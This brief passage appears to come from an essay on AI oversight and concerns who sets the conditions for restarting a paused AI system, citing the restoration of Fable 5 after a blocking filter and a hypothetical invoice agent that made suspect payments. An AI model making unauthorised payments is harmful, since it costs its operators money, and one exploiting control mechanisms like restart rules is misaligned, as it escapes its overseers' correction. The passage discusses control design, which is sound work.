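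Someone also has to decide when the target may run again. Anthropic restored Fable 5 after training a filter to block the method that had worried the government. An invoice agent might be allowed to restart once its operator has cancelled the suspect payments and tested the agent on similar ones. If the overseer could set and change the restart conditions itself, it could turn a pause of a few minutes into a permanent shutdown.
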